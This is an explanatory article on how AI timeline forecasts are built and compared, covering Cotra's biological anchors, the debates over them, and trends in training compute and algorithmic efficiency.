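# Forecasting AI Timelines from Biological, Compute and Benchmark Evidence, and Weighing the Sources

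## What an AI timeline forecast predicts and how it is built

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when AI systems will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing all the work of a research laboratory. Forecasters express it as probabilities spread over future dates. As early as 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a forecast by the AI Futures Project, a small research group. Research institutes, survey teams, prediction platforms and the heads of AI companies now publish such forecasts. People who work on AI safety use them to judge how much time remains for research and regulation.

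Published AI timeline forecasts differ widely. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). AGI loosely means an AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. Some of this spread comes from disagreement about AI, but forecasters also predict different events and attach different conditions to them, so readers have to check both before comparing dates.

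### Reading a distribution over dates

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, reviewed a range of forecasts and reduced each to a few numbers, some of which it interpolated. It lists Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, which is based on estimates of the brain's computation, at 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. These probabilities are cumulative, so the model assigns 39% to the period between 2030 and 2050 and 31% to the second half of the century. The remaining 22% covers arrival after 2100 or never.

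A forecast can also be read from probability to date. Cotra's model reaches 10% in 2031, 50% in 2052 and 90% some time after 2100. Forecasters call these dates the 10th percentile, the median and the 90th percentile. Newspapers quote the median, which on its own leaves out how widely the dates are spread. Someone who planned for 2052 would be ignoring a one-in-ten chance of arrival by 2031.

Most timeline distributions are heavily skewed toward later dates, because the forecast event cannot happen in the past but obstacles could delay it by decades. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a median of mid-2032 for the full automation of coding, with an early percentile of mid-2027 and a late one of 2085. The early date is five years before the median, and the late date is more than fifty years after it.

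A distribution also changes as years pass without the event. If 2030 passes without transformative AI and nothing else has been learned, the 8% is removed and the remaining probabilities are divided by 0.92, so Cotra's probability of transformative AI by 2050 becomes 39/92, or about 42%.

### Which event, and under what conditions

Five milestones turn up again and again.

- Transformative AI (TAI) is AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Cotra's model forecasts this one. Convergence Analysis' *Timelines to Transformative AI* uses the term for AI capable of causing such a change, which could exist in a laboratory before anyone had put it to wide use.
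- AGI has no settled definition. The AI Futures Project has largely given the word up in favour of narrower milestones.
- High-level machine intelligence, a term from the surveys that the group AI Impacts runs among AI researchers, means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
- Full automation of labour, from the same surveys, means that for any occupation someone could build machines that do the job better and more cheaply than people.
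- An Automated Coder is an AI for which a leading lab would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is the definition in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

The third and fourth sound almost alike, but researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey put the third at 2042 and the fourth at 2098, as Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports.

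The AGI forecasts quoted earlier are hard to compare because they describe different events. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. More than half the panel must also agree that such a system exists. Hassabis's forecast of 2028 or 2029 is for "human-level" AI, a much looser standard. He may be more optimistic than the panel about the technology, or he may have an easier event in mind, and the two dates alone are not enough to tell how much of the twenty-year gap comes from each. An AI that took over all the programming at a leading lab would qualify as an Automated Coder but could still fail the panel's test because it fell short in a single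 occupation, such as accountancy.

When one milestone includes everything another requires, the stricter one can't be more probable than the looser one by the same date. This makes some forecasts comparable even when their milestones differ. A 2050 median for the stricter milestone is compatible with a 2035 median for the looser one, but the reverse would be a contradiction. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists several meanings of "timelines" that have no such simple relation, including the time until AI has some physical impact on the world and the time until human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

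A forecast's conditions matter as much as its definitions. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they had been unclear about whether their dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. Their supplementary material implied that the dates did, but some of the group had assumed the opposite. Since August 2026, their forecasts have been conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. The same condition applies to the later claim by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly an AI that a company would rather use with no human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without any AI.

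To turn a conditional forecast into an unconditional one, a reader has to estimate how likely the condition is. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of reaching an AI milestone by a certain year if development continues at full speed, and a 10% chance if governments or companies deliberately slow it down. If the chance of a slowdown is 30%, the unconditional forecast is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%.

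The Forecasting Research Institute's panel used a condition of another sort. Its median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100 and, if it does, a 50% chance by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying through gives about 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the unconditional halfway point is somewhere in the late 2050s. (This treats the panel's separate medians as one person's beliefs, which is only roughly right.)

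### From compute to a date

Many forecasts are based on training compute, the total amount of computation used to train an AI model. It is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 10^15 operations a second for 10^7 seconds, a little under four months, perform 10^26 FLOP. Because the numbers are so large, forecasters count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. An increase from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP is two orders of magnitude.

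Scaling laws make compute useful for forecasting. When developers train language models with more compute, increasing model size and the amount of text together, the error in predicting the next word falls along a smooth curve. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about the same fraction of the remaining error that training can reduce. Developers can therefore predict a large model's error from the errors of small ones. The curve does not show how low the error must be for a model to run a research project, so every compute-based forecast also needs an assumption that ties compute to ability.

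Better algorithms reach the same performance with less compute. Forecasters account for this with effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. A lab that trains on 10^26 FLOP with algorithms ten times as efficient as the base year's has 10^27 FLOP of effective compute. Lifland and colleagues point out that the efficiency gain depends on which measure of performance one picks. They also doubt that a single figure for training compute still determines ability as well as it once did.

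Now let R be the effective compute that the milestone requires, A the amount available today, and g the factor by which the available amount grows each year. After t years developers have A × g^t. Setting that equal to R and taking logarithms gives the waiting time:

t = log10(R / A) / log10(g)

The forecast estimates the number of years remaining by dividing the gap in orders of magnitude by the number of orders of magnitude that developers gain per year.

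In an invented example with round numbers, A is 10^27, and g is 10 because physical compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve by a factor of 2.5. If R, the amount the milestone needs, is 10^32, the gap is five orders of magnitude and takes five years to close. If g is only 3, the same gap takes ten and a half years. A tenfold error in R shifts the date by one year when g is 10 and by about two years when g is 3.

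Nobody knows R, so the forecaster puts a probability distribution on it, and the formula converts that into a distribution over dates. In the table's last column, growth slows after year five from tenfold to twofold a year.

| Requirement | Effective compute needed | Wait at steady tenfold growth | Wait if growth falls to twofold after year five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 10^29 | 2 years | 2 years |
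| Median | 10^32 | 5 years | 5 years |
| 90th percentile | 10^37 | 10 years | about 22 years |

The slowdown does not change the early dates but more than doubles the time until the last one. This is one reason real forecasts have such long tails. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* lists chip production, investment, recruiting and energy as limits that could slow growth this way, and identifies AI systems that speed up AI research as an opposing factor.

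Uncertainty about R can be enormous. Epoch AI notes that the estimates in Cotra's report run from 10^24 to 10^52 FLOP. At tenfold growth a year, reaching the high estimate would take 28 years longer than reaching the low one.

The formula works for any quantity that grows by a steady factor. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* applies it to the revenue of the leading AI companies, which was around $20 billion at the end of 2025 and growing about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, revenue would grow 5,000-fold in six years, reaching $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, at the end of 2031. The paper calls the method a little silly, because every earlier technology boom levelled off, but gives it some weight anyway. A compute forecast needs similar caution because it assumes that effective compute alone is enough to reach the milestone. If some unknown discovery is also necessary,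 the forecast date will be too early.

### Kinds of evidence and how they fail

Forecasters draw on several sources for these inputs. Studying brains and evolution gives a rough estimate of how much computation intelligence takes. Records of past training runs show how fast compute and algorithms have been improving. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, measure what AI systems can do and how quickly that changes. Measurements inside AI companies indicate how much AI already speeds up AI research. Base rates show how often comparable efforts have succeeded or comparable upheavals have happened. Surveys, prediction platforms and individual forecasters add human judgment, which may draw on any of the other sources.

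Any of these sources can be noisy, though the noise shrinks as measurements accumulate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. A gap that takes six years at the old pace would take two years at the top of that range and more than four and a half at the bottom. The estimate also depends on which models one counts. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one could argue from public models alone for a single jump with no lasting change of pace, but that unreleased models make this argument hard to sustain. Even so, METR's report was the largest single reason Lifland and colleagues moved their dates forward in November.

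More data does not correct a source that measures the wrong thing. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks favour tasks that a program can mark as passed or failed, whereas real work is messier. His criticism is mainly of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes at a given success rate. If he is right, adding a thousand tasks of the same type would make the curve very precise but leave the forecast just as wrong about research work. Correcting the forecast would take a different kind of evidence, such as records of what AI accomplishes inside companies.

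A trend can also be well measured and relevant but about to end. In December 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, another member of the AI Futures Project, thought benchmark progress had recently sped up because companies were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. He expected the pace to fall back once reinforcement learning consumed most of the training budget. Zvi observes that by November 2026 the trends had accelerated instead, so a break in either direction can surprise forecasters. Even without a break, a forecast can depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) finds that one setting in the AI Futures Project's model, which governs whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, could move the Automated Coder's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049. Past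 data constrain such a setting only weakly, because curves that fit the same data can diverge later.

Forecasters choose between two styles of forecast largely according to how much they worry that trends will break. An inside view is based on the details of the case itself, such as how much compute the milestone needs, who will pay for it and how quickly algorithms improve. An outside view sets most of those details aside and uses how often similar cases turned out a certain way. Cotra's model is an inside view. Tom Davidson's "semi-informative priors" method is an outside view, which treats each past year of AI research as a failed attempt and estimates the probability that the next one will succeed.

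Epoch AI compares Cotra's inside-view forecast with Davidson's outside-view forecast. Cotra gives 8% by 2030 and 47% by 2050, while Davidson gives 6% and 11%. Cotra's probability rises so much because projected compute passes through the range of plausible requirements during those decades. Davidson's method has no such threshold. Epoch's reviewers add that outside-view models put a lot of probability on dates centuries away, which most likely correspond to futures where AI needs several unforeseen breakthroughs. Some Epoch staff weighted the two approaches equally, and others trusted the inside view more.

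## Computation requirements estimated from brains and evolution

The hardest input to estimate in a compute forecast is R, the amount of computation needed to reach the milestone, because no AI has reached it yet. Forecasters have therefore tried to estimate how much computation the human brain performs, since it is the only system known to have general intelligence.

Moravec's 1988 prediction of human-level AI by 2010 was based on an estimate of this kind. He took engineers' rough estimate of the computing needed to imitate the retina's image processing and scaled it up to the whole brain. This gave about 10^13 operations a second, a speed he expected machines to reach by 2010. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later estimated about 10^16 operations a second and predicted human-level AI for 2029. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, also extrapolated the growth of computing and has given dates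 around 2028 since at least 2011.

The hardware arrived on time or early. Japan's Earth Simulator passed 10^13 operations a second in 2002 and its K computer passed 10^16 in 2011, but neither brought human-level AI. A machine as fast as the brain can run a brain-like program, but someone still has to produce that program. Modern AI does this through training, which takes vastly more computation than running the trained model for a second. Cotra's 2020 report tries to estimate the computation needed for training.

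### How fast the brain computes

Cotra started from a 2020 study by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Both worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research. Carlsmith tried to estimate how many operations per second would be enough for a computer to do what the brain does, given the right software. He did not try to count what the brain "really" computes, which has no agreed meaning.

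His main method is to count signals between neurons. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other, and each passes on a signal roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second. If imitating the effect of one signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, imitating them all takes about 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP a second. He compared this with the compute used by artificial systems that do the work of a known part of the nervous system, such as the retina. He also derived an upper limit from physics. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so the brain's 20 watts could power at most about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second.

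Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the human brain's abilities, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. His central range, 10^13 to 10^17, spans a factor of ten thousand. Much of that spread comes from uncertainty about how much computation it takes to model a single signal across a synapse, which a more accurate synapse count would not reduce. If the chemistry inside each neuron matters more than the simple models assume, the true figure could be well above this range.

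### The cost of training a brain-sized network

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, offers six ways of getting from the brain to a training requirement, which she calls biological anchors. Three of them share one method and carry most of the weight. They assume that a transformative model would be a neural network of roughly the brain's computing power, and they estimate the cost of training it from the way smaller networks behave:

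training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model performs in a "subjective second", the time it takes to handle as much material as a person handles in one second. For a language model, that material is three or four words. P is the number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. K × P^α is the number of data points needed to train them, and H is the length of each data point in subjective seconds. Multiplying the last two terms gives the total experience the model needs, and F is the computation required for each second of it.

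Cotra set F at 10^16, ten times her central estimate for the brain, because human designs may use computation less efficiently than natural ones. She got P by dividing F by the FLOP per second that each parameter accounts for. In typical networks each parameter accounts for 1 to 100 FLOP per input, and she expected a transformative model to process 0.1 to 10 inputs a second, based on how often synapses fire, how fast people read and speak, and how quickly they react. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. She chose about 30, which makes P roughly 3 × 10^14, a little below the number of synapses in a brain. Her scaling estimates were K = 1,700 and α = 0.8.

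Now suppose each data point lasts one subjective hour, so H = 3,600.

- P^0.8 is about 3.8 × 10^11, and multiplying by 1,700 gives 6.5 × 10^14 data points.
- At 3,600 seconds each, they add up to 2.3 × 10^18 subjective seconds, or some 74 billion years of experience.
- At 10^16 FLOP per second, the training run takes 2.3 × 10^34 FLOP.

Developers would train many copies of the model side by side, each running much faster than a person thinks, so the 74 billion years would fit into months. The requirement falls to 6.5 × 10^30 FLOP if each data point lasts one second instead of one hour, and rises to 2 × 10^38 FLOP if each lasts one year. Cotra's program draws the inputs from probability distributions instead of multiplying central values, so her published medians differ somewhat from these products.

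The formula magnifies uncertainty about the brain. Because P is proportional to F, a tenfold increase in F raises the computation required for training by a factor of 10^1.8, or about 63. Carlsmith's range of four orders of magnitude for the brain's speed therefore becomes a range of about seven for training computation.

### Why the horizon matters so much

H, the effective horizon length, is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to a system made it better or worse. For a model that predicts the next word, one word is enough. For a model that handles customer-service calls, it might take a whole call, a few minutes at most, but Cotra expected less in practice because most of what makes an answer good or bad shows up in the answer itself. She considered anything from one second to several years plausible for a transformative model and called the horizon length her biggest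 source of uncertainty.

Cotra's case for a long horizon starts from how much experience machines need to learn. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on 300 billion tokens, or word fragments, which would take a person about 3,000 years to read. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, had 400,000 years of play, while professional players reach that level in a few years. An AI that could replace arbitrary workers, or do the hardest parts of science, would have to learn unfamiliar skills about as efficiently as people do. Cotra doubted that researchers would design such a good learning method by hand. They might have to train models to be good at learning, which is called meta-learning. Evolution presumably produced this ability in animals through trials that each lasted a generation, or months to years. If a training run needs trials of similar length, the horizon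 H is very large.

Cotra also gave reasons why H could be much shorter. A model can imitate experts, whose individual actions already reflect long experience. Human raters can reward a step that looks promising without waiting to see how the whole project turns out. Long reasoning consists of short steps that a model could learn separately, and a rule learned on small problems sometimes carries over to large ones, as with addition. Finally, the slow part of a skill may be simple. In a toy example, she imagines a creature that must master a complicated body in order to walk, and must also discover that walking left for 10,000 steps earns a reward. If N parameters control the body and M encode the direction, the effective horizon might be something like

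(N × 1 + M × 10,000) / (N + M)

With a million parameters for the body and ten for the direction, the resulting horizon is about 1.1 steps, even though one part of the task takes 10,000 steps. OpenAI's program for the game Dota is a real example. Games last about 20 minutes, but the program played well with a horizon of about two minutes because its skill in close combat made up for mediocre long-term strategy.

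Nobody could measure which of these considerations matters most, so Cotra split the possibilities into short, medium and long horizons and treated each as a separate anchor. *Forecasting transformative AI*, a plain-language summary by Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, reports that technical reviewers found this the most contentious part of the analysis. Some thought all the important tasks might lie toward the short end.

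### The lifetime, genome and evolution anchors

The lifetime anchor is based on the computation one brain performs from birth to age 32. That is about a billion seconds, which at 10^15 FLOP per second comes to 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI's guide to Cotra's report gives about 10^27 FLOP before the final adjustments, a thousand times more. Cotra then raised the median to 10^28. One reason was that human inventions usually perform worse than their natural counterparts. Another was that a lower figure would have implied a substantial chance that a training run the size of AlphaStar's would produce transformative AI, and AlphaStar's had not. The anchor also treats a newborn's brain as an untrained network, though evolution shaped that brain for hundreds of millions of years.

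The evolution anchor estimates the total computation performed by animals' nervous systems over evolutionary history. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) sets out the arithmetic. The first neurons appeared about a billion years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds. At any given time, about 10^21 animals with neurons were alive, and the average one performed about as much computation as a nematode, a tiny worm, at 10^4 FLOP per second. Multiplying these gives 10^16 × 10^21 × 10^4 = 10^41 FLOP, nearly all of it performed by very small animals.

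The genome anchor is a compromise between the two. It keeps the brain-like F of 10^16 but sets P to the number of bytes in the human genome, about 750 million, on the idea that the genome is the part evolution had to "learn". Each trial is a whole life, so the horizon is long. With a horizon of one year, the formula gives about 7 × 10^33 FLOP. A full-sized network at the same horizon needs 2 × 10^38, and the difference comes entirely from its larger number of parameters. Cotra gave this anchor less weight because successful AI systems, unlike genomes, have very many parameters and do relatively little computation with each.

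The table gives Epoch AI's figures for all six anchors. Cotra's text gives a slightly wider range for the three network anchors, from about 10^31 to 10^38.

| Anchor | What Cotra counts | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | Training with data points of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | Training with one parameter per byte of the genome and a long horizon | 10^33 | 10% |
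| Medium-horizon network | Training with data points of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | Training with data points of 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animals since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%, and Cotra kept the other 10% for the possibility that all six anchors are far too low. She set the weights by judging how plausible each comparison is, not by calculation.

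To combine the anchors, Cotra gave each a distribution around its median and added the distributions in proportion to their weights. If each anchor's weight sat entirely at its median, adding the weights from the lowest median upward would give 30% after the genome anchor and 60% after the medium-horizon network, so the combined median would be at the medium-horizon anchor. The extreme anchors widen the distribution in both directions but have little effect on its middle.

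All these amounts are based on the algorithms of 2020. To get dates, Cotra projected when a developer could afford them. She assumed that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold, that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years, and that spending on one training run would eventually reach 1% of the largest economy's output. According to Karnofsky, training a model ten times the size of a human brain on tasks that take days to months of thought would have cost about a million trillion dollars in 2021. Cotra's projections gave a 50% chance that a developer could afford the necessary computation by the early 2050s.

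### Whether the comparison with biology constrains anything

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, rejected this approach in a fictional dialogue in 2021. He argued that brains, evolution and AI researchers use computation in such different ways that you can't infer how much one will need from how much another used. Evolution tries random variations and keeps what survives, while researchers understand some of what they are doing and can skip most of the search. He compared using the anchors to predicting AGI for the year in which computers can draw 20 watts because the brain runs on 20 watts, a forecast nobody would make.

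Karnofsky replied that the evidence does not support the comparison with electricity. Computers have drawn more than 20 watts for decades without becoming intelligent, whereas AI performance improves systematically as developers add computation. Image and speech recognition began to work well as networks came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's computing power, and rough parallels between small networks and insects also seemed to hold. He wrote that he would have been interested in a forecast based on power if power consumption had tracked ability in the same way.

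Comparisons with animals are also weak evidence against very low compute requirements. Karnofsky puts GPT-3 slightly below a mouse brain in size, and most earlier models closer to a honeybee brain. An Open Philanthropy intern who compared AI systems with honeybees concluded that machines could probably do the most impressive things bees do. If Cotra's requirement were ten orders of magnitude too high, the models of 2020 should have matched primates, and they clearly did not. The evidence is weak because nobody knows how to compare a language model's abilities with a mouse's.

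Karnofsky's main reply was that the anchors are better for setting bounds than for picking a date. If researchers can use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did, then an amount that was enough for evolution should be enough for them. They may first find a method that needs less computation, perhaps one unrelated to today's networks, and the AI would then arrive earlier than the model predicts. On this reading, a new method does not refute the forecast, because the forecast only describes one computation-heavy route that would still be available.

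Yudkowsky replied that an upper bound is valid only if the compute-heavy method it assumes would reach the goal, and he doubted that it would. He suspected that a scaled-up version of GPT-3, trained in the same way, would stop improving at a level not much beyond GPT-3's. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to that design, with decades of additions, was a strong contender. Their main disagreement is about machine learning, and facts about brains can't settle it.

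Even if Karnofsky is right about the bound, a limit that researchers will probably beat should produce dates that are too late, so its median should not be anyone's best guess. Cotra accepted part of this. She expected her model to give too much probability to the next few years, when missing data or regulation might hold AI back, and too little to the distant future, by which time researchers would probably have found another route. She still treated the result as a rough central estimate because she judged that these errors roughly cancelled out. That judgment affects the final date as much as some of the anchors do.

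Yudkowsky and Karnofsky also argued about Platt's law, an old joke that people always predict strong AI about thirty years ahead. Yudkowsky pointed out that a 2020 report with a median of 2050 fits the law perfectly, and suggested that the report's adjustable inputs had allowed it to arrive at the usual estimate. Karnofsky answered that the historical record of forecasts fits the law only loosely, and that "a few decades" may have been a good prediction at the time. Moravec's date of 2010 was too early, but if human-level AI arrives in the 2030s, he will have been closer than most people in 1988, who didn't expect it at all.

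### What the evolution anchor leaves out

Evolution is the natural candidate for an upper bound because we know it produced human intelligence. But the estimate of 10^41 FLOP covers only the computation in animals' nervous systems. A developer who wanted to rerun evolution in a computer would also have to simulate the animals' bodies and enough of their environment, including weather, food, predators and rivals, for intelligence to be an advantage. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, and Jennifer Lin, a reviewer of Cotra's report, both raised this objection.

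The brains in the anchor perform 10^25 FLOP per simulated second. Using the same amount again to simulate their surroundings would only double the total, a negligible change in an estimate this uncertain. Spread over the Earth's surface, 10^25 FLOP a second comes to about 2 × 10^12 for every square ten metres on a side. That is about what a graphics card can deliver, and it could be enough to simulate a fairly detailed landscape. Divided among 10^21 animals, however, it leaves each one only 10,000 FLOP a second for its body and immediate surroundings. If every worm needed 10^11 FLOP a second, the total for the whole simulation would rise to about 10^48 FLOP.

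Published estimates disagree just as widely. In Ahuja and Schmidt's survey of the criticisms, Sempere's figure for the environment is too small to change the total, while simulating the whole Earth down to its molecules would take 10^60 FLOP. Ege Erdil, another forecaster, derived 10^45 from the energy the Earth receives from the Sun, assuming the most efficient conversion physics allows. Ahuja and Schmidt used the efficiency of the human body instead and got about 2 × 10^40, slightly below Cotra's figure. Because the estimate shifts by almost five orders of magnitude with the assumed efficiency, it is no firmer than the worm count it was supposed to replace. Ahuja and Schmidt also spent about twenty hours trying to estimate the computation needed to simulate an environment, then gave up. They explain that a simpler world than the real one might be enough, but deciding how simple means guessing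 what evolution could have achieved with less, and the anchor was attractive because it used only what evolution actually did.

Erdil's second objection was that the Earth's path to intelligence may have been unusually short by luck, since only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to make such estimates. Another run of evolution could take far more attempts, and he allowed up to six further orders of magnitude for this. In the other direction, Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, argued that the anchor deserves a weight of 3% instead of 10% because evolution searches so inefficiently.

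Adding six orders of magnitude to the anchor would not much change the forecast of someone who treats 10^41 as a loose ceiling and expects researchers to succeed long before they reach it. The increase matters more to someone who relied on the anchor to convince sceptics that AI this century is likely, whatever one thinks of neural networks. Even at 10^41, Cotra's model gave only about an even chance of transformative AI by 2100 under the evolution anchor, and a few more orders of magnitude would remove most of that chance.

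None of the other anchors is strictly an upper bound. The network anchors come closest, but they rest on scaling laws that Cotra extended far beyond the models on which researchers had measured them. The lifetime anchor is closer to a lower bound, since it is the amount of computation that might be enough if machines learned almost as well as children, who are born with evolved brains. An upper bound on the computation required also gives a latest date only if the supply of computation keeps growing until it reaches that bound.

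### What has happened since 2020

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander concludes that the report was right to expect AI to improve largely through more computation and better use of it. He considers its median forecast, in the 2050s, about twenty years too late, mainly because algorithms improved much faster than Cotra had assumed. She had already moved her median to 2040 by 2022.

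His figures also allow a test of the lowest anchor. He estimates that GPT-3's training took about 10^23 FLOP and that effective compute has since grown roughly 10.7-fold a year. Six years of growth at that rate gives about 10^29 FLOP, measured by what 2020 algorithms would need, which is above the lifetime anchor's median of 10^28. AI has not had an effect comparable to the industrial revolution, so at least the lower half of that anchor's distribution now looks wrong. This conclusion depends on a shaky growth estimate, and the anchor had a weight of only 5%. The short-horizon median of 10^32 is still three orders of magnitude higher than the current estimate.

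Alexander believes that the short-horizon anchor has also failed, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and by early 2026 could do many that take hours, without amounting to AGI. This argument confuses two quantities. METR's time horizon describes what a finished model can do, whereas Cotra's effective horizon is how long a model must wait for feedback during training. Language models learn much of what they know by predicting one token at a time. If they can still do hours of work, then training with short feedback has generalized to long tasks, as Cotra thought it might. That makes the short-horizon anchor more plausible, but no one has yet tested its claim that a brain-sized network trained this way would be transformative at around 10^32 FLOP.

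His argument against the longest horizons is stronger. Most human projects take less than a year or can be divided into parts that do, and long projects get finished even though many employees stay at an AI company for no more than a year. The AI Futures Project guesses that AI will need a horizon of a few weeks to a few months before it can seriously speed up its own development. If training needs no more than that, the upper part of the long-horizon range is too high. Alexander adds that dropping every anchor except the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days would barely change the model's dates.

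His critics think this defence concedes their point. Multiplying several rough guesses can work well when each guess is nearly right. Five factors that are each off by a factor of two, in random directions, produce a typical error of less than a factor of five. But the method doesn't protect against an input that has no connection to the question, which is how the critics see the nematodes. In their view, a process that included worms' nervous systems in the calculation gives little reason to trust the other anchors either, even though an absurdly high figure happened to balance a very low one.

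They also dispute Alexander's claim that the kind of change in method Yudkowsky expected has not occurred. Since 2024, developers have got large improvements from letting models reason at length before they answer. One estimate cited in the debate puts GPT-5's training compute at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, only two or three times as much as GPT-4's, whereas each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before. The anchors do not account for computation used after training. Alexander regards this as a small deviation from the trend that does not matter on a scale of a dozen orders of magnitude. Others argue that it changed the relation between training compute and ability, the one relation Cotra's forecast needed.

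Yudkowsky joined the debate and called his critique clearly correct in retrospect. He put more blame on the foundation for taking the report seriously than on Cotra for writing it. Daniel Kokotajlo thought the report was valuable. He had gone through Cotra's spreadsheet years earlier, replaced the inputs he thought wrong and got a median of around 2030, and he still regards his later forecasts as building on her work. Yudkowsky thought this proved the report was not valuable, because if the same model can produce either 2030 or 2050, people must be starting from an intuition and choosing inputs to match. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people commonly fit models to their intuitions and that his own still play a central part.

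Yudkowsky's doubt about whether the GPT approach would keep improving looks worse now than it did in 2021, though later models' abilities also come from training methods that GPT-3 lacked. His criticism of Cotra's method has held up better, because the anchors spread the requirement over more than ten orders of magnitude, and the dates within that range came from weights and growth rates that she chose by judgment. Alexander is reassured that corrected growth rates bring an updated version of her model to about 2030. But the people who made the correction already knew how fast AI had improved, and nobody has yet built the AI whose date the model was meant to predict.

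## Growth in training compute and algorithmic efficiency

Scott Alexander's correction to Cotra's dates came mostly from faster growth rates. In the formula for the waiting time, this is g, the factor by which effective compute grows each year. Researchers can estimate it from training runs that have already happened, so it should be easier to pin down than R. They usually treat it as the product of four growth rates:

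g = spending × computation per dollar × length of training run × algorithmic progress

Physical training compute grows as spending rises, computation gets cheaper and training runs get longer. Estimates of its growth rate agree fairly well, but estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year.

### Spending, chips and time

Epoch AI keeps a database of notable models, such as highly cited, widely used or record-setting ones. To measure growth, it plots the logarithm of each model's training compute against its publication date and fits a line, whose slope gives the yearly growth. In the November 2026 update of its *Trends in AI*, Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train the largest language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold.

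| Growth rate | Measure | Latest figure per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | Purchase price of the cluster used for the largest run | about 3× | 2.5× to 3.5×, depending on what one counts |
| Computation per dollar | Chip performance that a dollar buys | 1.49× since 2023 | 1.25× to 1.47× for an earlier estimate of 1.35× |
| Length of training run | Training time of the largest language models | 1.4× | 1.3× to 1.5× |
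| All three together | Training compute of the largest language models | 5× | 4× to 6× |

The 3× for spending comes from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) and covers chips, servers and cabling. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts growth in hardware investment at 2.5× over the past decade. The 3.5× is the growth in the cost of a whole training run, which already includes the run's length because longer runs occupy the chips for longer. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, close to the growth Epoch measured directly. The three separate rates in the table multiply to about 6.3, which is a little too high, but they come from different datasets and periods.

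Chip performance per dollar improves in spurts. According to Epoch, it was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation. A growth rate measured over three years therefore depends on how many chip generations fall within that period.

The choice of models affects the compute trend too. In an analysis of models published up to May 2024, Epoch AI found that training compute grew 5.3-fold a year from 2010 among models that ranked in the ten largest when released, but only 4.2-fold a year after 2018. Including AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing programs that used most of their compute to simulate games, lowered the later rate to 3.3-fold. Training compute for language models grew 9.5-fold a year from 2017, because they started small and were catching up with other models, then slowed to about fivefold a year after mid-2020.

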